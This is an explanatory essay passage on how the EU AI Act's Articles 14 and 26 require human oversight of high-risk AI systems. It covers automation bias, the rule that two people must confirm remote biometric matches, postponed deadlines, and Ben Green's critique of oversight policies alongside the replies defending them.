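Rule 11 applies mainly to the person who signs, while the European Union's AI Act places its duties on organisations. The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, mark students' work or form part of certain medical devices.

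Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The design must enable overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What overseers must be able to do | Example: a system that ranks job applicants |
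|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | Know that it handles career breaks badly, and notice if it starts rejecting almost everyone |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high ranking may colour their own view of an applicant |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means "80% suitable" or "better than 80% of applicants" |
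| Decide not to use it, or override its output | Interview someone it ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | Halt the ranking and read the applications themselves |

(The examples are invented.)

Article 14 is unusual for a law in naming a psychological bias, but it requires only that the system enable people to remain aware of automation bias. Knowing that the AI made mistakes did little to protect Vicente and Matute's participants. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that awareness is also hard to enforce. They question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of requiring only awareness of it.

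Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Hallsworth writes that the Act doesn't address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. He is wrong about skills, since Article 26 requires competence and training, but he has a point about attention and motivation. Neither article specifies how long a person can keep watching or how many cases they can review in an hour. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but the Act doesn't state this. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

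A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If two checkers each wrongly confirm 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 16%. Requiring both to confirm also blocks more true matches. If each wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, both will confirm only 81%.

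The benefit of having more than one checker depends on their working separately. Butler Snow's motions carried three lawyers' names, but each lawyer relied on someone else. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator either, though pooling the results of people who had worked alone did help with spreadsheets. The rule also need not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

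These duties don't apply yet, so nobody can say whether they improve checking. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The delay also gives standards bodies more time. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and no test for overseers, so companies will look to technical standards for the details. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have been drafting one that covers human oversight. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. If a standard required only a stop button and a training manual, compliance would be easy to audit but would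 show little about whether anyone catches errors. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. The evidence, he argues, suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He concludes that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because a government can point to the human overseer as its safeguard and avoid asking whether it should use the system at all. The policies can also shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the worker who failed to correct it.

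Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision would first have to justify doing so and show that research supports its proposed form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval.

His criticism is much stronger for tasks where the person checking can't look up the answer. It is fair to hold a lawyer responsible for checking a citation, because looking it up gives a definite answer. A social worker has no such way to check a prediction that a child will come to harm. Holding the social worker responsible may lead only to a sign-off without a real check, or to a habit of following the algorithm to be safe. Two of the radiologists who read brain scans described a similar pressure.

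Defenders of human oversight reply that people have failed mostly under conditions in which anyone would fail. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that effective overseers need enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit their role. The AI Act does much to support the first two by giving overseers the right to override the system and requiring that they understand it. Self-control and intentions depend more on the workplace. An overseer who must clear 200 cases a day, or whose manager complains about every override, has little authority in practice.

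Accountability has some experimental support. In a later version of the flight-simulator experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer of the errors that come from relying on automation. What people are accountable for presumably matters, since a worker judged on speed has a reason to check less. The simulator also had accurate gauges to check against, which a person reviewing a prediction doesn't have.

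Outside scrutiny can provide some of the pressure that an opponent provides in court. Laux argued in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that institutions should be designed for overseers who may be incompetent or have bad incentives, using collective decisions, transparency and ways to hold overseers to account. Butler Snow's outside review is one example of such scrutiny, and it gave the court enough confidence not to suspend the three lawyers. But it took 28 lawyers to recheck the citations, even though each check had a definite answer. Auditors of a hiring system would first have to decide what counts as a wrong rejection.

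These replies are more compatible with Green's proposal than they seem. If time, training and authority make oversight work, an agency should be able to show this before it starts using a system. It could test its staff on past cases with known outcomes, giving them the same time and workload as in the job. Some of the recommendations would be wrong, and the agency would publish how many of those the staff reversed.
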